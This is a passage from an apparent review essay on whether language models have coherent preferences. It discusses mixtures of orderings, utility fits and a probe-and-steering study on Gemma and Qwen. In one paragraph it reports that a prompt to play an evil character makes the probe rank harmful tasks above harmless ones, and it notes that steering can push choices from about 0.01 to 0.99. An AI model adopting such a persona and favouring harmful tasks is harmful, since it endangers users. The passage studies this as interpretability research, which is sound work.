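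Their alternative is that a model draws one of several orderings each time it answers. Suppose it uses the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time, though every ordering is coherent. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The number of orderings needed varied widely, and for the traffic dilemmas it was one for Gemma 4 31B and effectively 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

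The factual tasks give a reason not to read each ordering as a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in another, but it is implausible that the model has several goals concerning Denver. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, yet they speak of plural values in the moral task on the basis of the same statistics. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several orderings. A more direct test would be to elicit many comparisons after one piece of reasoning, as Smolin and Wilder did for beliefs, and check whether a single ordering fits them all.

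Other evidence favours a single preference ordering, at least for newer and larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models in four domains, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. But the paper also reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour. Predicting held-out choices is much easier than predicting what a model does elsewhere, because the held-out choices are more answers to the same question. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-utility option in just over 60% of open-ended questions.

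### A direction for preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in activations. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to do, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. On new tasks, the predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics the probe hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe on a separate text-encoding model did worse, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain these correlations.

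They then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. In Gemma, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 with strong negative steering to about 0.99 with strong positive steering. A random direction had no effect. Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 and best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. An analyst who steered only at layer 32 might have concluded that the model doesn't use the direction.

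This is evidence against one of the explanations of the mouse, because we wouldn't expect a system with a separate fixed rule for each pair of tasks to contain a single direction that controls nearly all its choices. But steering can't show whether the direction records how good a task is or how bad it is. If it recorded how bad a task is and the model always chose the worst, Gilg and colleagues would have seen the same results. They call the direction a preference because they assume, reasonably, that the model chooses what it prefers.

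The attribution also depends on the persona. With no persona prompt, Gemma's probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones by 4.52. With a prompt to play an evil character, it scored harmful tasks higher by 1.15, which fits the character's choices. The text-encoding baseline didn't reverse. The probe's direction therefore seems to represent what the current character favours, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a further set of preferences shared by all the characters. So "Gemma prefers harmless tasks" is true of its default character but may not be true of the weights.

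The same probe, trained only on choices between tasks, also scored true statements higher than false ones, by an average of 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. The probe's direction may represent whatever the model is inclined to endorse, whether a task or a claim. If so, truth probes and preference probes might each partly measure the other property. Testing them on true statements the model disfavours and false statements it favours would help to separate the two.
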